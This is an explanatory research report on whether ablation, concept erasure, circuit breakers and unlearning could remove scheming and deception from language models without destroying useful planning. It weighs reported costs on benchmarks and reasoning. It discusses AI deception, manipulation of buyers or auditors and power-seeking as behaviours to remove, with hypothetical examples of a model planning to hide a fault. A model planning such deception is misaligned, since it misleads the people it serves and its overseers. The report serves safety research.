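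Suppose an ablation lowers the per-step success rate p from 99% to 97%. On a one-step benchmark, that is a loss of 2 points, which a developer might well call negligible. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) to about 22% (0.97⁵⁰). The number of steps the model can complete half of the time, ln 0.5 / ln p, falls from about 69 to about 23.

This calculation assumes that every step needs the deleted representation. If only 10 of the 50 do, success falls to about 49% instead of 22%. Planning may well consist of a few decisions that depend on looking ahead, with many routine steps between them.

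Real errors aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The instructions contained the plan, so the models didn't need to make one. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but completed fewer than half of the sequences correctly by the fifteenth turn. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further, except in models trained to reason in writing before answering. An ablated model makes more mistakes and so has more of them in its context, which can lead to further mistakes, so pᵗ can understate the loss.

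Error recovery, by contrast, can reduce the loss over many steps. Suppose the model notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes before they matter. The harmful error rate is then 0.2% per step for the intact model and 0.6% for the ablated one, so the ablation lowers success over 50 steps only from about 90% to 74%. But noticing a mistake may depend on the same representation as avoiding it. If the ablation also halves the repair rate to 40%, the harmful error rate rises to 1.8% and success falls to about 40%. A one-step test would show the same 2-point loss in both cases.

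### Measuring the cost properly

A sound estimate needs matched controls for every reported task. Anthropic's J-space study had them for only some of its tasks. The experimenter should also try at least two replacement values. If zeroing a representation lowers useful planning by 30 points and optimal ablation lowers it by 5, then most of the 30-point drop comes from the zeros. If the loss is small under every method, the experimenter should then remove other likely routes at the same time, as He and Wu did.

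The edit should also be tested at a range of strengths. Ahmad and colleagues note that zero, mean and resample ablation each remove a different amount of the signal, which is set by the data rather than the experimenter. In their models, responses were nearly linear within the natural range of activations and levelled off beyond full reversal. If useful planning declines steadily from the weakest edits onwards, it probably depends on the representation. If it stays steady until a sharp drop near the strongest setting, the cause could be unnatural activations or the failure of a back-up.

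The planning tasks should include the same kind of problem at several lengths, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50 steps. Scores at each length would show whether small losses accumulate. If the experimenter also ran the longer tasks while correcting each mistake before the next step, comparing those scores with the normal ones would help show how much of the loss comes from worse individual steps and how much from worse recovery after mistakes.

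Finally, the experimenter should keep the edit in place, train the model briefly on ordinary tasks and test it again. The intact model and the randomly edited one need the same training, or general improvement could be mistaken for recovery. Retraining lets later layers adjust to unfamiliar values, so any remaining loss is less likely to come from spoofing. The result may depend on which weights are trained. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) describes a way to repair models after some of their weights are removed. It reports a score of 58.83 from compensating the attention modules and 57.00 from compensating only the MLPs.

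The retest after retraining has to measure the unwanted behaviour as well as useful planning. Suppose an edit cuts manipulation from 60% to 10% and useful planning from 80% to 50%, and retraining then brings useful planning back to 75%. If manipulation stays at 10%, the lasting loss in useful planning is about 5 percentage points, but if it returns to 55%, the retraining has undone most of the edit.

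## Can a concept be erased without removing what is correlated with it?

Concept erasure changes a network's activations so that a given class of classifier can no longer recover a chosen concept from them. The best methods provably change the activations as little as possible. Researchers developed these methods mostly for fairness, and a standard test is to remove gender from the activations for short biographies and still predict each person's profession. Some professions are mostly female and others mostly male, so removing gender can also remove information about profession. Removing deception from a network that should still be able to plan raises the same problem.

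### From many deletions to one

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on BERT. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. If the concept has two values, each linear classifier that INLP trains is a single vector w, which classifies an activation x by the dot product w·x. Projecting w out of every activation makes that product zero. A new classifier can often still detect the concept along another direction, so INLP needs many rounds of training and deletion.

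INLP deletes whichever direction each classifier happens to use, which may not be the one that matters most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the best deletion of a fixed size by setting up a game:

min over θ, max over P, of the total of loss(y, θ·Px)

Here y is the concept label, θ holds the classifier's weights and P is a projection that removes a set number of directions. The classifier is trained to predict the label, and the projection is chosen to make even the best classifier fail. On BERT's activations for the biographies, removing one direction was enough. As a baseline, always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

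| Method | Directions removed | Gender recovered | Profession predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

INLP lowered profession accuracy by seven points, while the adversarial method hid gender just as well and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Most of the drop under INLP therefore came from the method rather than from the loss of gender information.

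Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that gives the answer directly, without a search:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation, r(x) is its erased version and μ is the average activation. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which gives how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. C is the matrix of covariances between the activations and the concept labels. W is (Σ^½)⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse (the ordinary inverse when one exists). W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WC, which are the rescaled directions that vary with the labels. LEACE centres and rescales the activation, picks out the part that varies with the labels, undoes the rescaling and subtracts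 the result from the original activation.

The formula enforces the condition Cov(r(X), Z) = 0, where X is the original activation, r(X) is the edited activation, and Z is the label. This holds exactly when every class has the same average edited activation. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation, so once these averages match, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This is true for any convex loss function, including those usually used to train classifiers. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations of any edit that combines a linear map with a shift and meets this condition. The condition holds exactly only on the data used to fit the formula.

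A two-coordinate example shows how LEACE keeps the change small. Suppose both coordinates average zero, the first has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The concept shifts only the first coordinate. Ordinary projection sets that coordinate to zero, turning (3, 1) into (0, 1), with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with its best linear estimate from the second coordinate, turning (3, 1) into (1, 1), with a mean squared change of 1. Later layers then receive a more normal combination of values, which should reduce the spoofing that Li and Janson measured.

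### What erasing grammar costs

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* shows how much the choice of erasure method can change the apparent loss in accuracy. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before grammatical information was removed. Each method was compared with a random control that removed the same number of directions.

| Information removed | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
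|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

To erase grammatical relations from BERT's representations, INLP removed 779 directions and LEACE removed 41. After either method, a linear probe identified the relations about as accurately as always guessing the most common one. But BERT's word prediction dropped by 85 points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE. An experimenter who had only INLP would have concluded that BERT can predict almost no words without information about grammatical relations.

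Giving the deleted labels back to the model helps to separate the effect of losing the concept from the effect of losing whatever else was removed with it. When Elazar and colleagues did this after erasure with INLP, accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case they had removed something besides the concept. In the later study, accuracy for grammatical relations recovered to 96.6% with LEACE and 87.1% with INLP. The check is rather lenient because it involves some retraining, which can itself raise accuracy.

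Each of these edits changed BERT in one place. In a running model, later layers may recover the part of speech from context. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased it at the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the erased activations to the second, fitted LEACE again there, and repeated this through the last layer. Fitting every layer on the intact model could have failed, because each edit changes the next layer's input. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

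| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

This is strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech, but losing it can't fully explain the Pythia results. The frequency predictor has no information about which part of speech fits the context, yet it did better than the erased Pythia models, so the altered activations must also have disrupted those models' later processing. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. An older erasure method raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, so the measured increase in loss can differ greatly even among methods that guarantee linear erasure.

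The damage also depends on which concept is removed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) removed the attention heads most essential to each of several linguistic properties. Removing the heads for named entities, such as people and places, raised the model's loss by 4.22. Removing those for semantic roles (who did what to whom) raised it only 0.1 more than removing random heads did. The paper cautions that the removed heads may have carried other information too.

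### Two directions at an angle

Even an exact erasure harms a useful ability if the network stores the two along overlapping directions. Let u be a useful direction and v the erased one, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. An activation of length 5 lies along u, so a later layer that reads along u gets 5.0. Projecting out v gives 5u − 3v, because the activation's component along v is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The useful readout is now

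5 − 3 × 0.6 = 3.2

The loss is 36%, which is the square of the cosine. A cosine of 0.1 would give a loss of 1%, and a cosine of 0.9 would give a loss of 81%.

The same rule helps to explain the random controls. Removing k random directions out of d shrinks any readout by an average fraction of k/d. Elazar and colleagues removed 264 random directions from BERT's 768, an average loss of 34%, yet word prediction accuracy fell by less than five points. This is probably because all the readouts shrank by similar proportions, so the right word usually still scored highest. Erasing v shrinks the readout along u by 36% but may leave others at full size, which is more likely to change the model's prediction. When 738 random directions are removed, the average loss is 96%, which leaves very little difference between the words' scores.

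Later layers could recover some of the lost signal. The vector 5u − 3v still has length 4, and its size depends on the original signal, so multiplying the new readout by 1/0.64 brings it back to 5.0. A network can learn to do this if training continues after the edit. A frozen network can recover the signal only if one of its components already compensates for the loss, or if the same information reaches later layers through another path.

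Noise limits how much even training can restore. Suppose every direction carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the signal was originally 5 times the noise. A retrained layer that reads along the direction of the remaining vector gets a signal 4 times the noise, a loss of 20%. If the cosine between u and v were 0.95, the signal would be only about 1.6 times the noise. If u and v were the same direction, there would be no signal left to amplify.

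### When the data create the overlap

Two concepts can also be correlated in the experimenter's data even when their directions in the network are perpendicular. Suppose that planning adds (1, 0) to an activation and deception adds (0, 1). Suppose also that 80% of the deceptive texts in the training set involve planning, compared with 20% of the honest ones. The average deceptive text then differs from the average honest one by (0.6, 1), because it contains more planning as well as more deception. Projecting out this difference removes about 26% of the planning readout. If both groups contained equal amounts of planning, the difference would be (0, 1), and projecting it out would leave the planning readout unchanged.

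The correlation also forces a choice about what counts as erased. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that if a task and a concept are associated, and each has two values, an edit can't do all of the following:

- make the concept linearly unreadable across the whole dataset
- make it linearly unreadable among examples with the same task label
- keep any linear signal for the task.

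The invented data show why. After the edit, let m₁ be the average activation for texts with planning and m₀ the average for texts without it. If no linear reader can detect deception within either group, deceptive and honest texts in the same group have the same average. The average across all deceptive texts is then 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀, and the average across all honest texts is 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀, a difference of 0.6(m₁ − m₀). Deception is unreadable across the whole set only if this difference is zero, which means that m₁ = m₀ and no linear reader can detect planning.

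LEACE guarantees the first of the three, so on correlated data it has to give up one of the others. He and colleagues tested it on image networks, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four networks, the erased attribute remained readable among images with the same task label. They also tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the erased concept was the presence of a chest tube. The tube was still detectable after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasure looked successful when all patients were considered together, because an attempt to detect the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

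Their variant applies LEACE's condition within each task group instead of across the whole dataset. In the X-ray test, it regained most of the task performance that ordinary LEACE had lost, and left about as much information about the tube readable within each diagnosis. The diagnosis still gives a clue about the tube, but anyone who knows the diagnosis already has that clue. *Null It Out* had warned that gender could be hidden across a whole dataset and still be readable among the nurses in it.

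This could matter when a network trains further after an erasure. In one of Belrose and colleagues' tests on the biographies, erasing gender lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced a measure of the gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158, possibly because the retrained classifier picked up traces of gender within professions.

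Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE. Like LEACE, it must remove all covariance with the concept, but it must also leave the covariance with a chosen task unchanged. This is possible as long as the directions for the concept and the task don't coincide after rescaling. They tested SPLICE on the last layer of Llama models, trying to stop the models from guessing "he" or "she" from stereotypes about jobs while keeping factual cues, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied for each one-unit increase in a cue.

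| Model | Cue | Intact | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |

A value of 1 means that the cue has no effect, so both methods nearly eliminated the stereotype. SPLICE kept more of the factual cue's effect, although in Llama 2 7B it made that effect stronger than before. Preserving the covariance with a task evidently doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

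SPLICE has limits that matter for planning. Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in the middle layers, where Anthropic's researchers found the intermediate steps of reasoning. They also proved that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions after a linear final layer is retrained with no penalty on the size of its weights, because what that layer can recover depends only on which directions were removed, and both methods remove the same ones. The result of He and colleagues also implies that if SPLICE erased deception from correlated data and preserved planning, deception would have to stay readable either among the texts that involve planning, which is where scheming would be, or among those that don't.

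### What linear erasure misses

Suppose a network stores "turn left" as +1, "turn right" as −1, and 0 when it has no plan. If left and right turns are equally common, the average activation is 0 whether or not the network has a plan. The covariance between the activation and the label "has a plan" is therefore zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a classifier that uses the activation's absolute value detects every plan.

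Real activations also carry information in nonlinear form. *Null It Out* used INLP to remove gender from a set of word vectors. A linear classifier could then recover gender only 49% of the time, but a small neural network still recovered it 85% of the time. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found over 90% nonlinear recovery after applying their own method. A transformer's MLPs are nonlinear too, so a linearly erased concept may remain available to later layers, though these results don't show whether those layers use it in that form.

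Methods for nonlinear erasure have improved. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of dependence that is zero only when the activations and the concept are statistically independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to lower this measure step by step while preserving other information. On versions of BERT trained for the task, nonlinear classifiers still predicted the concept 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied, but performed close to chance after Obliviator.

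The loss of task accuracy varied widely. It was smaller for more capable models, and when the researchers supplied task labels to identify the information to protect. With task labels, the method could erase gender from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's activations on the biographies with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on how a particular model has learned to represent the concept and the task, and need not reflect a link between them in the world. The loss grew when they made the data more lopsided, so that one dialect supplied most of the happy messages and another most of the sad ones.

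Fully erasing a concept limits how well any method can preserve a correlated one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the goal as erased activations that carry almost no information about the concept and as much as possible about the original activations. Suppose half of the texts in the invented dataset are deceptive. Any detector of planning that works from fully erased activations must label the same fraction q of deceptive and honest texts as planning. The true fractions are 0.8 for deceptive texts and 0.2 for honest ones, so its error rates are at least |0.8 − q| and |0.2 − q|. These add up to at least 0.6, which makes the average error at least 30%, even if the original activations identified planning perfectly.

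Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open and warns that nonlinear erasers may harm unrelated information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) claims guarantees for a method that makes a representation independent of the concept but keeps enough information to recover the original when the representation and the concept are combined.

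Most of this work edits activations that have already been computed and trains a new classifier on the result. Editing them inside a running language model is harder, because the next layer was trained on activations in the original format. *MANCE* (2026) may work better there, since it keeps each edit close to the pattern of natural activations. But it has to look up similar natural activations for every new input, and it works less well where there are few of them.

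### Labels for planning

No published study appears to erase planning as a concept. *Internal Planning in Language Models* comes fairly close, but it measures how much information activations carry about later outputs without deleting any of that information. An erasure experiment would need activations from many problems and a label for each, such as "this problem needs look-ahead". It is easy to collect the activations but hard to define a good label.

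Problems that need look-ahead also tend to be harder and longer. LEACE removes whatever varies with the label, so it would also remove signals of difficulty and length. If the model then stopped after a few steps because it no longer represented the problem's length, the experimenter might count this as a failure of planning. Jenner and colleagues, for example, chose chess puzzles that a weaker network got wrong, so their criterion for look-ahead was partly a measure of difficulty. This was reasonable for their purpose, but using that criterion as the label for erasure would confuse look-ahead with difficulty.

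An experimenter could instead apply the erasure within groups of problems of equal length and difficulty, as He and colleagues did within each diagnosis, or build matched pairs of problems. For example, two routes on the same map might have the same number of turns, but on one the turn that points towards the destination is always correct, while on the other the traveller must first go the opposite way. If the intact model solves both equally often, the label is no longer correlated with length or difficulty, as far as the experimenter can measure them. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for the erased concept separately within each task class, and the same check would suit planning.

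The choice of examples also determines whether the edit removes a plan's content or something closer to the capacity to plan. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) fits LEACE only on text where the concept applies. For grammatical number, this would erase the difference between singular and plural but keep the information that a noun is coming. If every example contains a planned rhyme and the labels identify which one, the edit erases the choice of rhyme. If the labels mark only whether a plan is present, the edit might erase a general signal that the text calls for planning and leave the plans intact, as in the example of left and right turns.

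Labels based on what the model finally writes would also miss alternative plans. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use, so removing every trace of the plan a model was going to follow could still leave an alternative intact.

Labels for deception raise the same difficulties, as do training methods such as representation rerouting, which also learn from examples sorted into harmful and harmless. For deception, researchers can at least remove the correlation with planning in advance, by building a dataset with equal numbers of planned lies, unplanned lies, planned honest answers and unplanned honest answers. If erasing deception with this dataset still damaged honest planning more than a matched control did, the overlap between deception and planning would probably be in the network rather than in the dataset.

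## What have circuit breakers and unlearning cost, and would the result carry over to planning?

Unlike concept erasure, which applies the same formula to every activation regardless of the text, circuit breakers and unlearning retrain a model so that its activations change on chosen texts and stay almost the same on others. Both methods have greatly reduced harmful output with little apparent loss on general benchmarks. Whether they could remove scheming with as little loss depends on what the training uses to distinguish the two kinds of text.

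### How representation rerouting works

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but users can still trick them into answering. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a training method, representation rerouting, that targets the activations that occur while a model produces a harmful answer, regardless of the trick that led to it.

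The method needs two sets of text. For the harmful set, the researchers had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers to them. If the model in training already refused such requests, they deleted the request and kept only the answer, so that the text would activate representations of the harmful content rather than of refusal. The retain set contained ordinary instructional conversations and a dataset about exaggerated refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. For Llama 3, they added examples of proper refusals. Leaving these out made the model more robust to attacks but less capable.

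At each training step, the original model and a copy of it read the same samples. Let h₀ be an activation in the original and h the matching activation in the copy. On harmful text the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(harm) = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If h₀ = (3, 4), the loss starts at 1, falls to 0.6 when the copy's activation h reaches (5, 0), and reaches 0 at (4, −3). Because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and 0, it stops changing h there. Without the maximum, training would continue until h pointed in exactly the opposite direction, where a later layer could use the same content with its sign reversed.

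On retained text the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L(retain) = ‖h₀ − h‖

The total at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L(harm) + α(t/2T) · L(retain)

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the harm loss therefore starts at about 10, falls to 7.5 halfway through training, and ends at 5, while the weight on the other loss rises from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early training mostly disrupts the harmful activations, and later training puts increasing weight on repairing the damage elsewhere. The researchers applied the harm loss at only two layers and trained small added matrices instead of the model's own weights.

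Rerouting is in one respect less precise than projecting out a direction, because it turns the whole activation away from where it pointed, not just the harmful part. The model may then write nonsense. The method's precision comes entirely from doing this only on some texts.

### What circuit breakers cost

Zou and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests under ten conditions, nine of which involved an attack. They compared circuit breakers with adversarial training, which trains a model against examples of an attack. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions in conversation, and the last column gives the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

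| Model | Harmful requests answered | MT-Bench | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| with adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

By these measures, selectivity was very high, but the averages hide some changes. Both models lost about 2 points on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Mistral's loss disappears in the average because other scores rose, including its score on GSM8K maths problems, which went from 42.9 to 44.1. Llama's GSM8K score barely changed, from 78.6 to 78.5. Multi-step arithmetic therefore survived, although the harmful set was not meant to disrupt it.

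The models with circuit breakers also refused more harmless requests, a larger drawback that the benchmark scores in the table don't show. The researchers took 500 harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and counted refusals, including garbled answers from the models with circuit breakers. Llama's refusal rate nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2% (about 11 requests to 31), and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Circuit breakers still compare well with adversarial training, which raised Mistral's rate to 10.6%.

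The tests with AI agents come closer to planning. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 100 requests to do something harmful with a software tool, such as emailing a named person that she had won a lottery. Circuit breakers reduced the share of requests it complied with from 58% to 8%, or from 82% to 14% when the researchers forced its reply to begin with the tool's name. Its score on a standard test of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. The researchers suggest that changing the harmful set might be enough to reduce power-seeking or dishonesty in the same way.

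The circuit breaker study did not test the method on planning, and its agent results are weak evidence that doing so would do little harm to the model's other abilities. The agent tests check whether the model calls the right tool, which it can do without working out a long sequence of actions, and the study focuses on single-turn conversations. False alarms would also add up over a long task. A 1% chance of one at each harmless step would interrupt about 40% of 50-step tasks.

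When the researchers trained on one category of harm and tested on the others, the protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. Training on harmful examples about deceiving auditors might therefore do little to stop a model from manipulating customers.

### Unlearning a hazardous subject

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model so that no one can extract it, even by tricking the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote the multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model that has unlearned this knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four answers.

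The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* introduces a method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Its loss has the same two parts as rerouting:

L = ‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + γ‖h − h₀‖² on retained text

Here u is a random vector that stays fixed during training, c sets the length of the target vector, and γ sets the weight of the retain loss. Under rerouting, any activation perpendicular to the original will do, while RMU pushes every activation on hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. With RMU, later layers therefore receive much the same input whether the text is about anthrax or smallpox.

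*Zephyr RMU*, the model card for a 7-billion-parameter chat model that went through this training, reports that accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 7.10.

MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a model could lose all its knowledge of one of them with little change in its overall score. Another version of Li and colleagues' paper reports scores by subject for CUT, a method closely related to RMU. CUT keeps RMU's retain loss but replaces its random vector with the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at [topic]" and "You are an expert at [topic]".

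| Questions | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (target) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Cybersecurity (target) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Both models lost essentially everything they knew about introductory virology, which is useful to medical students and not especially dangerous. The larger model also lost 15 points in general computer science. Losses were larger in subjects closer to the target, and the overall MMLU score shows almost none of these losses.

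The researchers found a similar pattern when they removed harmless subjects from Zephyr as an exercise. Unlearning international and professional law cut accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics only lowered accuracy on mathematics from 34.6% to 33.5%, but the model had not been far above guessing on mathematics before.

The choice of retain set explains part of the damage. The researchers had collected texts on general biology and general computing to protect those subjects, but CUT worked better with Wikipedia articles on all sorts of topics, because texts close to the target tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. This makes it harder to remove the target thoroughly while protecting the neighbouring subjects.

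The models in these unlearning tests date from 2023 and have 7 and 34 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence of which abilities suffer than of how large the losses would be in a current model. Later training on a little of the forgotten material can bring much of it back, so the removal is not permanent.

### Unlearning in models that reason in writing

In a reasoning model, unlearning has to remove knowledge from the long chain of thought as well as the final answer, and it can damage the reasoning too. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 14B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Qwen's final-answer accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 75.7% to 30.6%, but in 31% of cases its written reasoning still revealed relevant knowledge, for example by ruling out a wrong option. Forcing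 the model to start with an empty chain of thought reduced this only to 27%.

The researchers then extended RMU in two ways and called the full method R²MU. They had the model generate chains of thought about the hazardous texts and pushed the activations on those towards the random vector as well. They also added a second retain loss, which limited changes to the activations on worked solutions to maths problems. In the table, "reasoning" is the average score on two sets of competition-style maths problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

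| Training | Llama reasoning | Llama MMLU | Qwen reasoning | Qwen MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 53.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 49.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without the maths solutions | 0.0 | 45.6 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 52.6 | 46.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

With ordinary RMU, Qwen lost 17 points on reasoning and 5 on MMLU, while Llama lost 3 on reasoning and 7 on MMLU. In the last two rows, removing the maths solutions from the retain set cut Llama's reasoning score from 52.6 to zero but changed its MMLU score by less than 1 point. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss. MMLU was similarly uninformative when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's J-space.

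The zero probably means Llama stopped producing usable answers, because guessing on the multiple-choice science questions would have scored about 25%. So the score doesn't distinguish a loss of reasoning from a general failure to write out solutions.

Surprisingly, scrambling a model's reasoning about viruses also ruined its mathematics, most likely because chains of thought on any subject use many of the same activations. Models restate the question, test options and change course in much the same way in biology and algebra. RMU's retain set of general text was used throughout and protected the general knowledge that MMLU measures, but not written reasoning, presumably because the set contained little of it.

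The maths solutions in the retain set also protected Qwen's performance outside maths. On the graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 17.7% without those solutions and 48.0% with them, close to its original 50.0%. Protecting reasoning in one subject seems to protect it in others, which helps anyone who wants to remove hazardous biology and keep reasoning, but seriously hinders anyone who wants to remove a form of reasoning.

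The weight on the maths solutions mattered too. In Llama, raising it from 0.25 to 1 increased accuracy on one of the maths tests from 40.0% to 84.2%. With suitable weights, Wang and colleagues removed almost all the hazardous knowledge from the written reasoning and kept nearly all of the reasoning score. *REDaCT* (2026) also aims to remove the influence of the forgotten data from both reasoning and answers while keeping performance on everything else. It describes its approach as "collapse-free", which suggests that collapse was still a problem.

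### Planning is not a subject

Hazardous biology is a subject, so a retain set can leave it out. The developer collects texts on coding, mathematics, history and cookery, none of which mentions how to culture a pathogen. The retain loss therefore does not penalise losing that knowledge. Training on the harm loss can then remove it without raising the retain loss much, though this also damages knowledge of related subjects such as virology.

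Planning can't be left out of the retain set in this way if the set is meant to protect coding, mathematics and writing, because nearly all such text involves planning. A programmer decides what a function will return before writing it, a mathematician chooses a lemma because it will help prove a theorem, and a novelist plants a clue for a later chapter. If the harmful set also consists of planning, one loss destroys the representation while the other restores it.

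A simplified case shows how the conflict works out. Suppose a single number p measures the strength of a planning representation, with 1 as its normal value, and the network uses the same p for all texts. Training minimises

a·p² + b·(1 − p)²

where a is the weight on removing planning from the harmful set and b is the weight on keeping it in the retain set. The minimum is at p = b/(a + b). With equal weights p is 0.5, so the model loses half of its planning in both settings. If b is three times a, p is 0.75, which preserves three-quarters of the useful planning and three-quarters of the harmful planning. Changing the weights moves the result along a line without ever separating the two.

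If the developer dropped coding and mathematics from the retain set, p would fall to 0. But the model would also lose its ability to plan in those subjects, much as Llama lost its mathematical ability when the maths solutions were missing.

The conflict disappears if the network can set p to 0 on harmful texts and to 1 on retained ones, because both losses are then zero. Wang and colleagues' success probably depended on something like this. Reasoning about pathogens has a lot in common with reasoning about triangles, but the activations clearly differ by subject, so the model can learn to scramble its reasoning only when the subject is pathogens.

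For the same approach to work on deceptive planning, the planning would need an equally clear internal marker. The obvious candidate is a representation of the aim to deceive, or of what an overseer wrongly believes. If the model has such a representation while it plans, training could make it trigger the disruption. Training would have little to target if the aim is active only briefly at the start, or if the model has practised a deceptive routine so often that it no longer represents the aim. The individual steps may not provide a marker either, since hiding a flaw in a program may involve the same line-by-line work as writing a program without one.

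### What a narrower target would require

A developer who wanted to remove scheming but keep planning would therefore need examples that differ in their aim and very little else. Suppose a model has to sell a used van with a faulty gearbox. In the harmful example, it plans the conversation so that the buyer never asks about the gearbox. In the retained example, it discloses the fault and plans how to get a good price anyway. Both plans take several steps and depend on predicting what the buyer will do. If only the harmful example involved predicting the buyer, training might disrupt that ability too, which would make the model worse at honest negotiation.

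The retain set would also need texts that mention deception but aren't themselves deceptive, such as a detective story or a report on a fraud investigation. Zou and colleagues included data on exaggerated refusal for a similar reason, but their Llama model still refused more harmless requests than before.

The source of the examples also matters. In the circuit-breaker experiments, another model wrote the harmful answers and the model being trained only read them. That seems to work for instructions on making drugs, where the text contains the harm. But a scheme may never appear in the text, and a model reading about someone else's deception may not have the activations it would have while planning its own. Examples in which the model itself deceives would be safer, but researchers would have to catch it deceiving to collect them.

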